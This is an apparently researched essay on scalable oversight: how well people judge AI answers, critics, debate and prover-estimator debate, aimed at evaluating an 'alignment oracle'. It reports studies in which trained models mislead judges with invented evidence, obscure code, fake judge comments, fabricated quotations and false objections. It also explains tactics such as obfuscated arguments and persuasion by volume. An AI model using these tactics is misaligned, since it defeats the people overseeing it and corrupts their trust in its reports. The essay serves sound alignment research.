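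Christiano and colleagues also said that if they had to cope with a powerful AI at short notice, they would train many different reporters and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that gives an alarming answer no person would have given is probably not simulating a person. The method only works if training hasn't rewarded the reporters for being alarming or for disagreeing with one another. It also suits a yes-or-no question about a vault better than a forty-page argument, where some reporter will always find something to object to.

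Bowkis and colleagues are sceptical that good behaviour on easy questions will carry over to hard ones. They accept that models already do well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but people can judge writing reliably, so they consider this success weak evidence about tasks where people can't. For example, a developer might train an oracle to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope it becomes good at designing new ones. If the existing tests don't really measure honesty, the oracle has learned about something else. The developer also can't measure whether the skill carried over without a way to grade the new designs.

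A partial way around this is to use questions that are hard for novices but easy for experts. Novices grade the oracle during training. Experts then check whether it told the novices the truth or what they wanted to hear, and their verdicts aren't used for training. Passing this check would be encouraging, but the oracle might still behave differently on questions that are hard for the experts too.

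## How well people judge answers they could not have produced

Researchers can also test judges with questions that are hard for novices but easy for experts. A researcher who knows the right answers can show novices an AI's answers, ask whether each one is correct, and count the novices' mistakes. Most such experiments use questions about stories, code, law or medicine, where someone can establish the right answer.

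### The same model before and after training

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training on human approval makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained small language models with RLHF and had people judge answers from before and after training, without telling them which were which.

In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five freelancers, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, but at about 5,000 tokens it was too long to read properly in that time. Several people without a time limit had already determined the right answers.

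In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, and could run it on test cases of their own. A much larger set of tests, averaging 34 per problem, determined whether the program actually worked.

These judges only measured the result of training, during which an automatic stand-in supplied the reward. For the reading task, the stand-in was a reward model trained on either people's verdicts on similar arguments or the general preferences of chatbot users. For the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, because judges in a pilot study had mostly written two or three simple tests each.

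Training barely changed how often the models were correct. The judges' verdicts changed a lot:

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, chatbot users' preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

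The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, the judges were wrong more often than if they had flipped a coin. In the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't being lazy there.

The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, such as authoritative-looking statistics, and argued consistently for one side. The untrained model sometimes switched from defending answer A to defending answer B, which alerted judges. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so judges relied on their tests, which the code passed. One of its programs passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The untrained model's program for the same problem was also wrong, but it passed 58.3% of the full set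 and its bug was much easier to find.

When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled judges far less often. The stand-in rewards, not the training algorithm, therefore seem to have caused the damage.

### What was wrong with the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original paper's code and found problems the paper hadn't mentioned. In the reading task, the software cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. Since the model usually couldn't work out the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it, training could improve little besides persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues repeated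 the training, their model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then reran one of the two reading set-ups with a newer model, full passages and a few other repairs. This reversed the result, with accuracy rising from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again and hid them from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't rerun the other reading set-up or the programming one. The programming software also cut off around a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in the programming set-up.

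*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on LessWrong, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that popular training software often cuts text short, and that they had withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose. Real judges with little time can't check a long document either.

The critics seem right that the experiment is a poor guide to how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But they didn't repeat the part with human judges, and its results are still evidence of how well people judge answers. The judges had the passage in front of them and earned more for correct verdicts, yet they approved about two thirds of the wrong answers from the models trained on the reading task.

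The faulty set-up may also resemble an alignment oracle's training more than the repaired one does. A reward that can't detect whether an answer is right is a bug if the answer is in a story that someone forgot to include. For the last ten pages of the report on honesty, it's the normal situation. The rerun is good news for checkable questions, where being right is an effective way to earn a high grade, and says little about the others. (One difference is that an oracle might know the answer, while Wen and colleagues' models mostly couldn't.)

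*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern with a different model and tests. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top satisfaction rating. On a test about advising shoppers, the model also made more unverified claims and more statements that were true but misleading. But that experiment measured only the language of the answers, not whether it led anyone to make worse decisions.

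### Half an hour with a search engine

Giving novices much more than three minutes and an internet connection may not help them much, judging by results from GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. David Rein and colleagues had specialists write the questions so that the answers would be hard to find with a search engine. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), highly skilled non-experts spent over half an hour per question on average, with free use of the web, and got 34% right, compared with 25% for guessing. People who had or were working towards a PhD in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% after leaving out questions that the experts later recognised as flawed.

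These people were answering questions rather than judging answers, and someone who can't find the right answer might still recognise a good explanation of it. But the result suggests that time and a search engine are a poor substitute for expertise, and shows that the experts were fallible too.

AI models have since overtaken the people. When the test came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on its hardest part, GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard that is now archived, put the best model at 95.45% in September 2026. (This isn't a fair race against the human scores above, which are for the full set. Diamond contains only questions that two experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.)

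Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a judge once the AI is usually right, because a judge who contributes nothing can score very well. The best model got 189 of Diamond's 198 questions right. A non-expert who approved all its answers without reading them would judge 189 correctly, far more than one who trusted their own research, but would also approve all nine mistakes.

### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

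An influential success in assisted judging may have come partly from this kind of deference. In 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues had people answer hard questions while chatting with a language model. The pairs did better than either the people or the model alone. Participants said they had cross-examined the model and asked it for specific information, which would be encouraging if that was why they did better.

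*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) analysed the transcripts and found that, on factual exam questions, participants who ended up with the right answer had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who ended up wrong. Accuracy was highest when participants hadn't asked the model anything, and each further exchange was associated with about 7% lower odds of being right. The same pattern appeared when the experiment was repeated with a stronger model.

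Recchia and colleagues think many participants may have answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's. A made-up example shows how this can beat both the person and the model working alone. Suppose there are 100 questions with four options each. A person knows 30 of the answers and would have to guess the rest, for a total of about 47. The model gets 60% right, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 30 right from the person's knowledge and 42 of the other 70 from the model, for a total of 72, even though the person never found a flaw in the model's arguments.

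The advantage disappears as models improve. If a later model gets 90 of the 100 questions right, including all 30 that the person knows, the pair also gets 90, because the person catches none of the ten errors. Those are the errors that matter for an oracle, whose answers are supposed to go beyond what the judge knows.

The transcripts don't prove that people followed the rule. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which could produce the same pattern. The pattern was also absent from the other half of the 2022 experiment, where participants had five minutes to answer questions about long stories. Few participants could have known those answers in advance, so the rule can't explain a success there.

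Recchia and colleagues then ran a new experiment with questions chosen to be hard for people without special knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions, each with two possible answers. The participants could chat freely with a GPT-3.5 model. Half of them first read arguments the model had written for both answers.

The model alone got 75% right. People who only chatted with it got 69%, so their involvement made the result worse. Those who had read both arguments got 73%, which wasn't significantly different from the model. In a longer 2025 version of their paper, Recchia and colleagues add that reading both arguments improved accuracy on the questions the model got wrong. This slightly favours showing judges both arguments, but the judges who read them still did no better overall than if they had accepted the model's answers.

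### Research that made people surer of wrong answers

Their main experiment gave judges much better conditions. It paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to work through 48 questions each over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Each question went like this:

1. The participant read the question and its two possible answers, and gave a probability for each.
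2. They read GPT-4's answer and its reasons, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and revised the probabilities.
3. They researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave their final probabilities.

Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions (75%) correctly.

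The participants with research questions finished at 73% accuracy and those without at 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting every answer unread. The participants spent roughly 1,700 hours on research in total, at 20 minutes a question. They presumably caught some of GPT-4's mistakes, but if so, they must also have rejected about as many correct answers.

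When GPT-4 was wrong, participants on average became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident again after the research. The research was still somewhat informative, because it raised their confidence less for wrong answers than for right ones.

Some increase in confidence can be reasonable. Suppose judges start out 75% sure of every answer, then run a search that exposes one in five wrong answers and never casts doubt on a right one. A judge whose search finds nothing should then be about 79% sure. Confidence should drop to zero for the fifth of wrong answers that are exposed and rise to 79% for the rest, so average confidence in wrong answers should fall to about 63%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people took an unsuccessful search as stronger evidence than it was.

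Participants' explanations fit this. One who had backed a wrong answer wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Another found a legal question too difficult to settle and leaned towards the AI because it was usually right. Recchia and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes.

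GPT-4's research questions probably failed because too few of them were useful. A model that can't identify its own mistake can't easily suggest questions that lead someone else to it. For each of the 12 answers that GPT-4 got wrong, an expert reviewed the six questions it had suggested. The experts thought that only 39% of the questions would help a non-expert find the right answer, and only 55% of those GPT-4 had marked as high priority.

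These results are for non-experts, two-option questions and an old model, and Recchia and colleagues say the bias might be weaker with expert judges or better methods. They tested only simple forms of help. But they knew of no published experiment in which any method of assisted judging had beaten simply showing human judges a frontier model's own answer and reasons. A review they cite, covering 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, similarly found that when the AI was better than people at a task, people working with the AI typically did worse than the AI alone.

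The obvious danger with an alignment oracle is that a judge will spend a week looking for problems in its report on honesty, find none, and conclude that the method is sound. How strongly the failed search supports that conclusion depends on how likely the judge was to find a flaw if there was one. A developer could estimate that likelihood by mixing in some reports with known flaws and counting how many the judge catches.

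### Persuasion by volume

Nobody had told GPT-4 to persuade those judges. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied models that had been told to persuade people. In their first experiment, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to research them.

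The debaters raised agreement 8.3 points more than a neutral conversation did, and the AI models raised it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap only a little. The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, about 50 words every minute and a half instead of nearly 300 words at once.

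The short messages contained fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation compared with 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted most of the differences in persuasiveness, and predicted them better than the number of *accurate* claims did. People also barely noticed falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

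Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again. This is somewhat reassuring for politics, but it doesn't help when training an oracle, because training uses the grade the judge gives straight after reading.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a result that looks much more reassuring. In the study, 3,160 people used the researchers' own chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved another group's opinions by 0.36. Support for a monthly payment of $1,500 shifted by 1 and 21 percentage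 points, respectively.

The covert chatbot failed mostly because it had few chances to bring up basic income. Despite changes to the platform that encouraged talk about the economy, it never mentioned basic income to 40% of its users. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, their views would have moved by only about 0.06 standard deviations, but most of them saw just a few brief mentions. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably, and the participants' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations.

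The judge has asked the question and has to read the whole answer, so an oracle doesn't have to wait for its subject to come up. In this respect, judging is more like the open conversation than the covert one. The covert result is more relevant to an oracle that slips the same idea into many unrelated answers to try to change its judges' general outlook. In that case, the result gives some reason to think that a few passing mentions won't have much effect.

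Neither experiment shows that people make bad technical judges. Support for a basic income depends partly on values, so changing one's mind about it isn't necessarily a mistake. The participants weren't looking for errors and had no code to run. An alignment judge would have days instead of minutes and could ask a colleague to attack the argument. The persuaders were also told to persuade. An oracle needn't be, although training it on approval might lead it to do so anyway.

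The finding about volume probably does carry over. Few judges can check every claim in a forty-page report, and a large number of claims may make the case seem stronger whether or not they are true. A developer could limit the length of answers or have judges check a random sample of claims before reading the conclusion. But a length limit would exclude some sound arguments that need forty pages, and a random sample could miss the one false claim that makes an argument fail.

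### Experts grading their own field

All these judges were outsiders to the subject. Machine-learning conferences have partly measured how well experts judge research in their own field. In 2021, NeurIPS sent about a tenth of its papers to two separate committees, and Leike took his 77% agreement figure from this experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results for 882 papers.

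The committees agreed much less on the accepted papers alone. One rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. One committee picked 29 papers for talks or special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Leike's more encouraging figure of 94% agreement on the most highly rated papers probably comes from these selections. The committees disagreed on only about 6% of all papers when making them, mainly because both passed over nearly every paper, and random choices would have agreed almost as often.

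Some of this disagreement isn't error, because reviewers judge whether a paper is new and interesting as well as whether it is right, and many papers could reasonably have been accepted or rejected. But in four cases, one committee accepted a paper that the organisers eventually rejected for a fatal flaw. With only one committee, some of those papers might well have been published.

The conference had run the same experiment on a smaller scale in 2014, with 166 papers and 43 disagreements. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) later estimated that, after correcting for harsh and lenient reviewers, about half of the variation in scores was opinion that other reviewers didn't share. They also checked the papers' citation counts seven years on. Scores had a significant correlation with citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, so they concluded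 that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers and bad at identifying good ones.

This might suit an alignment judge, who can tolerate rejecting good answers but not approving bad ones. But a "poor" paper here means one that few people cited, and a widely cited paper can still be wrong.

Medical journals have tested peer reviewers on papers with known errors. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which researchers inserted nine major errors into reports of clinical trials and sent them to 607 peer reviewers. The reviewers found 2.6 of the nine on average. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* reports that in an earlier test with a fictitious paper, 68% of reviewers didn't realise that the results failed to support the conclusions.

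Reviewers are busy volunteers, so a well-paid judge with a week to spend should find more mistakes. These reviewers also had only the report to work from, while an alignment judge could often rerun the experiment. On the other hand, medical trials have well-known standards for what can go wrong, and nobody had optimized the mistakes to get past these reviewers. It's hard to say whether alignment judges would do better or worse overall.

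None of these experiments had alignment researchers grade alignment answers already known to be right or wrong. Such a test looks feasible for part of the field. Someone could plant hidden faults in small models, have an oracle investigate them, and collect 40 of its reports, half of which wrongly declare a faulty model safe. If five alignment researchers each spent a week on every report, the grading would take about four person-years. Repeating the test after training the oracle on their verdicts would show whether experts then accept more false reports, as Wen and colleagues' judges did. But the test would cover only faults that people know how to plant, and nobody has an answer key for whether the evidence about a new model is strong enough to justify releasing it.

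## Helping the judge with critics, debate and smaller questions

A judge who misses a flaw in a forty-page report may still recognise it when someone points it out. Assisted judging, which researchers usually call scalable oversight, depends on this. An AI does most of the searching for flaws, and the judge answers a smaller question than whether the whole report is right.

### Three ways to grade one report

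Suppose the oracle makes a mistake in its report on honesty. It argues that the model will stay honest after release because the tests covered every kind of situation in which the model would gain by lying. But nearly all the tests were short conversations, and users will give the model jobs that last for days.

The simplest help is a critic, a second model that looks for flaws:

1. The critic reads the report and returns a list of, say, eight problems with page numbers. One is that the tests hardly cover long jobs.
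2. The judge checks each item against the report and the code, and crosses out the ones that are wrong.
3. The judge grades the report in light of the flaws that remain.

The critic may miss things or make things up, and the oracle gets no chance to reply. In a debate it does. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game that would go like this here:

1. Two models, which can be copies of the same one, see the question and state their answers. Alice says the method is sound, and Bob says it isn't.
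2. They take turns making short statements. Bob says the tests left out long jobs. Alice replies that test 14 ran for three days. Bob answers that the model sat idle for all but the first hour of it.
3. They stop when neither expects another statement to change the judge's mind.
4. The judge opens the log of test 14, sees who is right about the idle time, and names the winner. Whatever reward one debater gains, the other loses.

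The judge has read a few sentences and one log instead of forty pages. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't tell whether a professional's move was good, but can count the score after two professionals have finished the game. The comparison holds only if both debaters choose their strongest points, because the judge never hears the rest.

Another option is to split the question:

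1. Someone breaks "Is the method sound?" into parts, such as "Do the tests run as described?" and "Do they cover long jobs?"
2. Judges grade the oracle's answer to each part separately, and split any part that is still too hard.
3. Someone combines the grades into a verdict on the whole report.

In amplification, a version Christiano and others proposed in 2018, an AI answers the parts of a question and a person combines the answers. The AI is then trained to answer the whole question directly, so that it can help with the parts of a larger one. Somebody has to think of the right parts, though. If nobody asks about long jobs, nobody notices the gap, whereas Bob earns his reward by looking for it.

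### What a limited judge can settle in theory

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to estimate how much a debate could add. They replaced the judge with a procedure $H$ that runs in polynomial time, and asked which problems it could settle with different kinds of help:

| What the judge sees | Condition for "yes" | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question $q$ | $H(q)$ | P |
| An answer $x$ | $\exists x\; H(q,x)$ | NP |
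| An answer and a criticism $y$ | $\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathsf{P}$ |
| A debate with polynomially many turns | $\exists x_0\, \forall x_1\, \exists x_2 \cdots H(q,x_0,x_1,\ldots)$ | PSPACE |

A judge who grades answers directly is in the second row. With a critic, Alice wins only if she has an answer $x$ that survives every possible criticism $y$. Each further turn adds another layer, and a long enough debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. For any problem in that class, some polynomial-time judge will reach the right answer if both sides debate perfectly.

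Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 78,499 primes below a million, one too many. The judge can't count them all, but can ask her how many are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong. Bob points to a half with a wrong count, Alice splits it again, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and test whether that number is prime.

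Debate can also handle claims that something doesn't exist, which often have no short certificate. If the oracle claims that no prompt makes a model reveal its password, Bob wins by producing one. If he is good at finding such prompts but finds none, the claim is probably true.

The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, which could take unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies $H$ without mistakes. For trained models and human judges to provide the same benefit, lying must also be harder than refuting a lie, and training must reach honest play and stay there. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results analogies, and think only experiments can establish whether people judge well enough.

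They worried that people might side with whichever debater agrees with their existing beliefs. Some conclusions also rest on many weak pieces of evidence, while a debate examines one line of argument. Alice can summarise all the evidence and let Bob attack any part of the summary, but they weren't sure this gives the right result in general. They also admitted that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds dangerous.

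Their own experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge, a small neural network, saw only six pixels of each picture. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the judge sided with the honest one 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, and 74.4% of the time if not. But neither debater could lie about a pixel, and most statements about an alignment method are much harder to verify than the colour of a pixel.

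*Debate is efficient with your time*, a 2026 theoretical paper, counts the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and concludes that very few can be enough. This is encouraging for an oracle whose judges need a week per report, as long as the debaters can lead them to the right bits.

### False arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates about physics problems in which people played all the roles. Dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make a vague statement and decide later what it had meant. The remedy was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved at the time of the statement. The copy wouldn't know how the debate had continued.

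They found no remedy for one tactic, which they called an obfuscated argument. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, but neither can find it.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a huge number made by multiplying two primes. Alice falsely claims that it has no prime factors (other than itself). She splits her claim in two, saying that there is no factor below some number $X$ and none above it. Bob knows from a quick test that factors exist, but not what they are. If he could always tell which half of Alice's claim was false, he could find the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that on an ordinary computer. So he has to guess. After many rounds, the judge checks some tiny range of numbers, almost certainly finds no factor there, and sides with Alice.

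Bob could present the proof behind his test instead. But Alice can then say that his proof contains an error and that she doesn't know where, which is what he says about her argument. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could learn to recognise this trick, because Alice's argument depends on an obviously hard search, but they couldn't find a way to recognise the obfuscated arguments about physics.

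Such arguments are easy to build. The dishonest debater starts with the false answer and looks for a related claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about a 50% chance of being true anyway. They assert this claim and repeat the process. With ten such claims, five will be false on average, which is plenty to support a false conclusion, and the debater doesn't need to know which five.

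Honest arguments often look no better to the judge than dishonest ones. Some honest arguments about physics had about 30 steps before they were half finished, and a mistake in any of many steps could have ruined the whole argument. In the unfinished examples Barnes and Christiano give, the largest disagreement on a final step was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

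An alignment debate could easily go the same way. Alice claims that a model has no hidden trigger that makes it deceive its users. She divides all possible inputs into 1,000 groups and claims that each is free of triggers. Bob has seen evidence in the training data that someone planted a trigger, but he doesn't know what the trigger is. If he challenges a group at random, he has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the one that contains it.

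This greatly weakens the theoretical guarantee. If the debaters can compute only for polynomial time, the judge in the complexity analogy can trust only conclusions in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who may also use random numbers. In the worst case, debate gives little more than checking a written proof. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn it. They doubted that such arguments could justify many important decisions.

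### Rewarding accurate doubts

Bob loses these debates because he must say where the mistake is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that he only has to say how likely each part is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, states her answer and Bob, the estimator, says how likely it is to be right.
2. Alice splits her argument into a few smaller claims.
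3. Bob gives probabilities for these claims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Alice picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 on that claim until it is small enough for a human to judge.

Alice earns a reward when she correctly names the direction of Bob's error, and the reward is larger when the error is larger. Bob loses whatever she gains. In the last round, Bob's error is measured against the human's verdict. In earlier rounds, his new probabilities are checked for consistency with his previous ones.

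In the hidden trigger example, suppose Alice now splits the inputs into five groups at a time. Bob knows there is one trigger but not where it is, so he gives each group a 20% chance of containing it, and almost no chance to Alice's overall claim that no group does. Alice doesn't know where the trigger is either, so she will probably pick a clean group, for which Bob's probability is off by 0.2. When she splits that group, he gives each smaller group a 4% chance. After five rounds, his probability is off by only 1/3,125. Alice can't earn much by attacking his probabilities, and she can't show that he was wrong to reject her claim.

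Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is dishonest, Bob always has a way to hold down her average reward, even if neither of them can solve the parts she has chosen. They also prove that if Alice is honest, she can always win, provided she knows the answer to every part of her argument and the argument is *stable*. An argument is stable with parameter $\rho$ if, when the chance of error in each part is at most $\varepsilon$, the chance that the conclusion changes is at most $\rho\varepsilon$.

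The paper's example is a claim that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before the majority changed, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument that needs all of its 50 parts to be true is much more fragile, with a $\rho$ of 50. Bob can defeat it by expressing a little doubt about every part, even if the argument is correct.

When Alice has no stable argument, the method rejects her answer, even if it is correct. This is the safer error, since a developer takes less risk by asking the oracle for another answer than by acting on a false one. But nobody knows how many of the arguments that matter in alignment are stable. A careful proof that a model is safe could easily be unstable, because it may have many steps that must all be correct.

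The guarantee could also require a lot of computation from Bob, proportional to $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts in each split. This factor is about 33,000 for five parts and a billion for ten. Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty is also small, at $1/\rho^{d+1}$ for a debate with splits $d$ levels deep. With $\rho = 4$ and $d = 5$, that is 1/4,096, and Bob's estimates have to be accurate enough for such a small difference to matter.

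An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 version corrects it. Another researcher in the field admired the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split questions into smaller ones.

### When people judge the debates

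Early experiments found that debate helped mainly when the debaters knew something the judge didn't. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges correctly answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Training or selecting the debaters to be more persuasive helped further. In the same year, Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. An alignment judge is somewhere between these two situations, because the judge can open every log but can't see everything the oracle knows.

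These experiments usually compare debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that judges did worse with an adviser than with a debate when the researchers had assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time. A real oracle would presumably be right more often than that, so these comparisons probably make debate look better than it is.

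*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest recent tests of debate, with 507 human judgements across five experiments. People chose between two statements about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as supersonic aircraft. They then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single adviser that was wrong half the time, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

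This is a real gain, but 57.6% is not much better than tossing a coin. GPT-5.2 got 84.8% right as a judge before reading any debate, and 90.4% afterwards. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, because the researchers gave about half of them a false belief about the topic at the start. Still, a developer would have got more accurate verdicts on these questions by asking the model. The experiment also doesn't show that debate beats giving people a model's own answer and reasons, since this adviser had to defend an answer it hadn't chosen.

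Using several judges helped more. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. They also asked some people a related question that the debate hadn't covered, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy on that question rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used disputed factual claims, people who read debates reached 70.1% accuracy. AI judges role-playing people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5%.

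Debaters can also win through style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as adding jargon, speaking at greater length or slipping in a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent person. The four tricks had effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

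Two features of the experiment could have made the effect larger than it would be in practice. The researchers kept only tricks that had already changed the verdict of at least one AI judge. They also left the opponent's speeches unchanged, so the opponent couldn't point out the trick to the judge, as a good debater would. But the effect could also be larger in practice, because nobody had trained these debaters to win. Training would favour any trick that worked, and might find better ones than the researchers did.

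How an assistant presents its help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) found that an AI assistant made people more accurate at checking facts in AI-written answers. People relied on the assistant too much when it displayed its own verdict, explanation and confidence, but trusted it more appropriately when it displayed only search results and evidence. A critic of the honesty report should therefore probably show the judge the log of test 14 before offering an opinion about it.

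### When models judge, and when debate becomes training

Researchers have done the more detailed work with a weaker model in place of the human judge, because AI judges can grade thousands of answers at low cost. They use problems with known answers to measure how often the judge is wrong.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that earlier studies showed AI critics help people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems. In those studies, larger models were better critics, but their own answers were also harder to criticise.

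Elasky and colleagues then tested critics on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, using five pairs of models. In each pair, a stronger model wrote solutions and a weaker one judged them. The judge's score gave equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones, so a judge gained little by approving everything. Adding a critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of the pairs and made no real difference for the other two. Where the critic helped, the judge's false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected hardly any more correct solutions. Rebuttals after the first round of criticism added no measurable benefit.

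In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked much less for itself after hearing from a critic, and summarised the criticism as if it were evidence. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a developer could run the same two checks before relying on a critic, by measuring whether it does better than the judges on reports with known flaws and whether the judges still open the logs when they have its list.

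In all these experiments, the judge assessed answers from models that had not been trained against it. It is harder for a judge with help to stay accurate during training, when a model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, where one model wrote solutions to mathematics problems and a weaker model judged them. In one of the two conditions, a critic trained alongside the writer argued that each solution was wrong. If the judge gave the writer a reward of $r$, the critic got $1-r$.

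Without the critic, the writer soon learned to fool the judge. It claimed that problems were flawed, used authoritative language and inserted fake comments from the judge. By 30% through training, about 90% of its solutions contained these fake comments. Its rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. With the critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before, and the writer's accuracy held up after peaking.

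The critic raised the peak only slightly, from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the lack of a decline more important. For an alignment oracle they are surely right, because a developer with no answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic wasn't fully honest, though. In early trials it won nearly every time by writing at great length, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. They now think debate training will produce debaters that exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In most runs, they told the critic to confirm correct solutions but rewarded it for defeating the writer, and it learned to attack everything. Against an even weaker judge, it made up quotations. In a similar experiment by another group in 2026, the writer became more accurate while the critic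 learned to deceive the judge with false objections.

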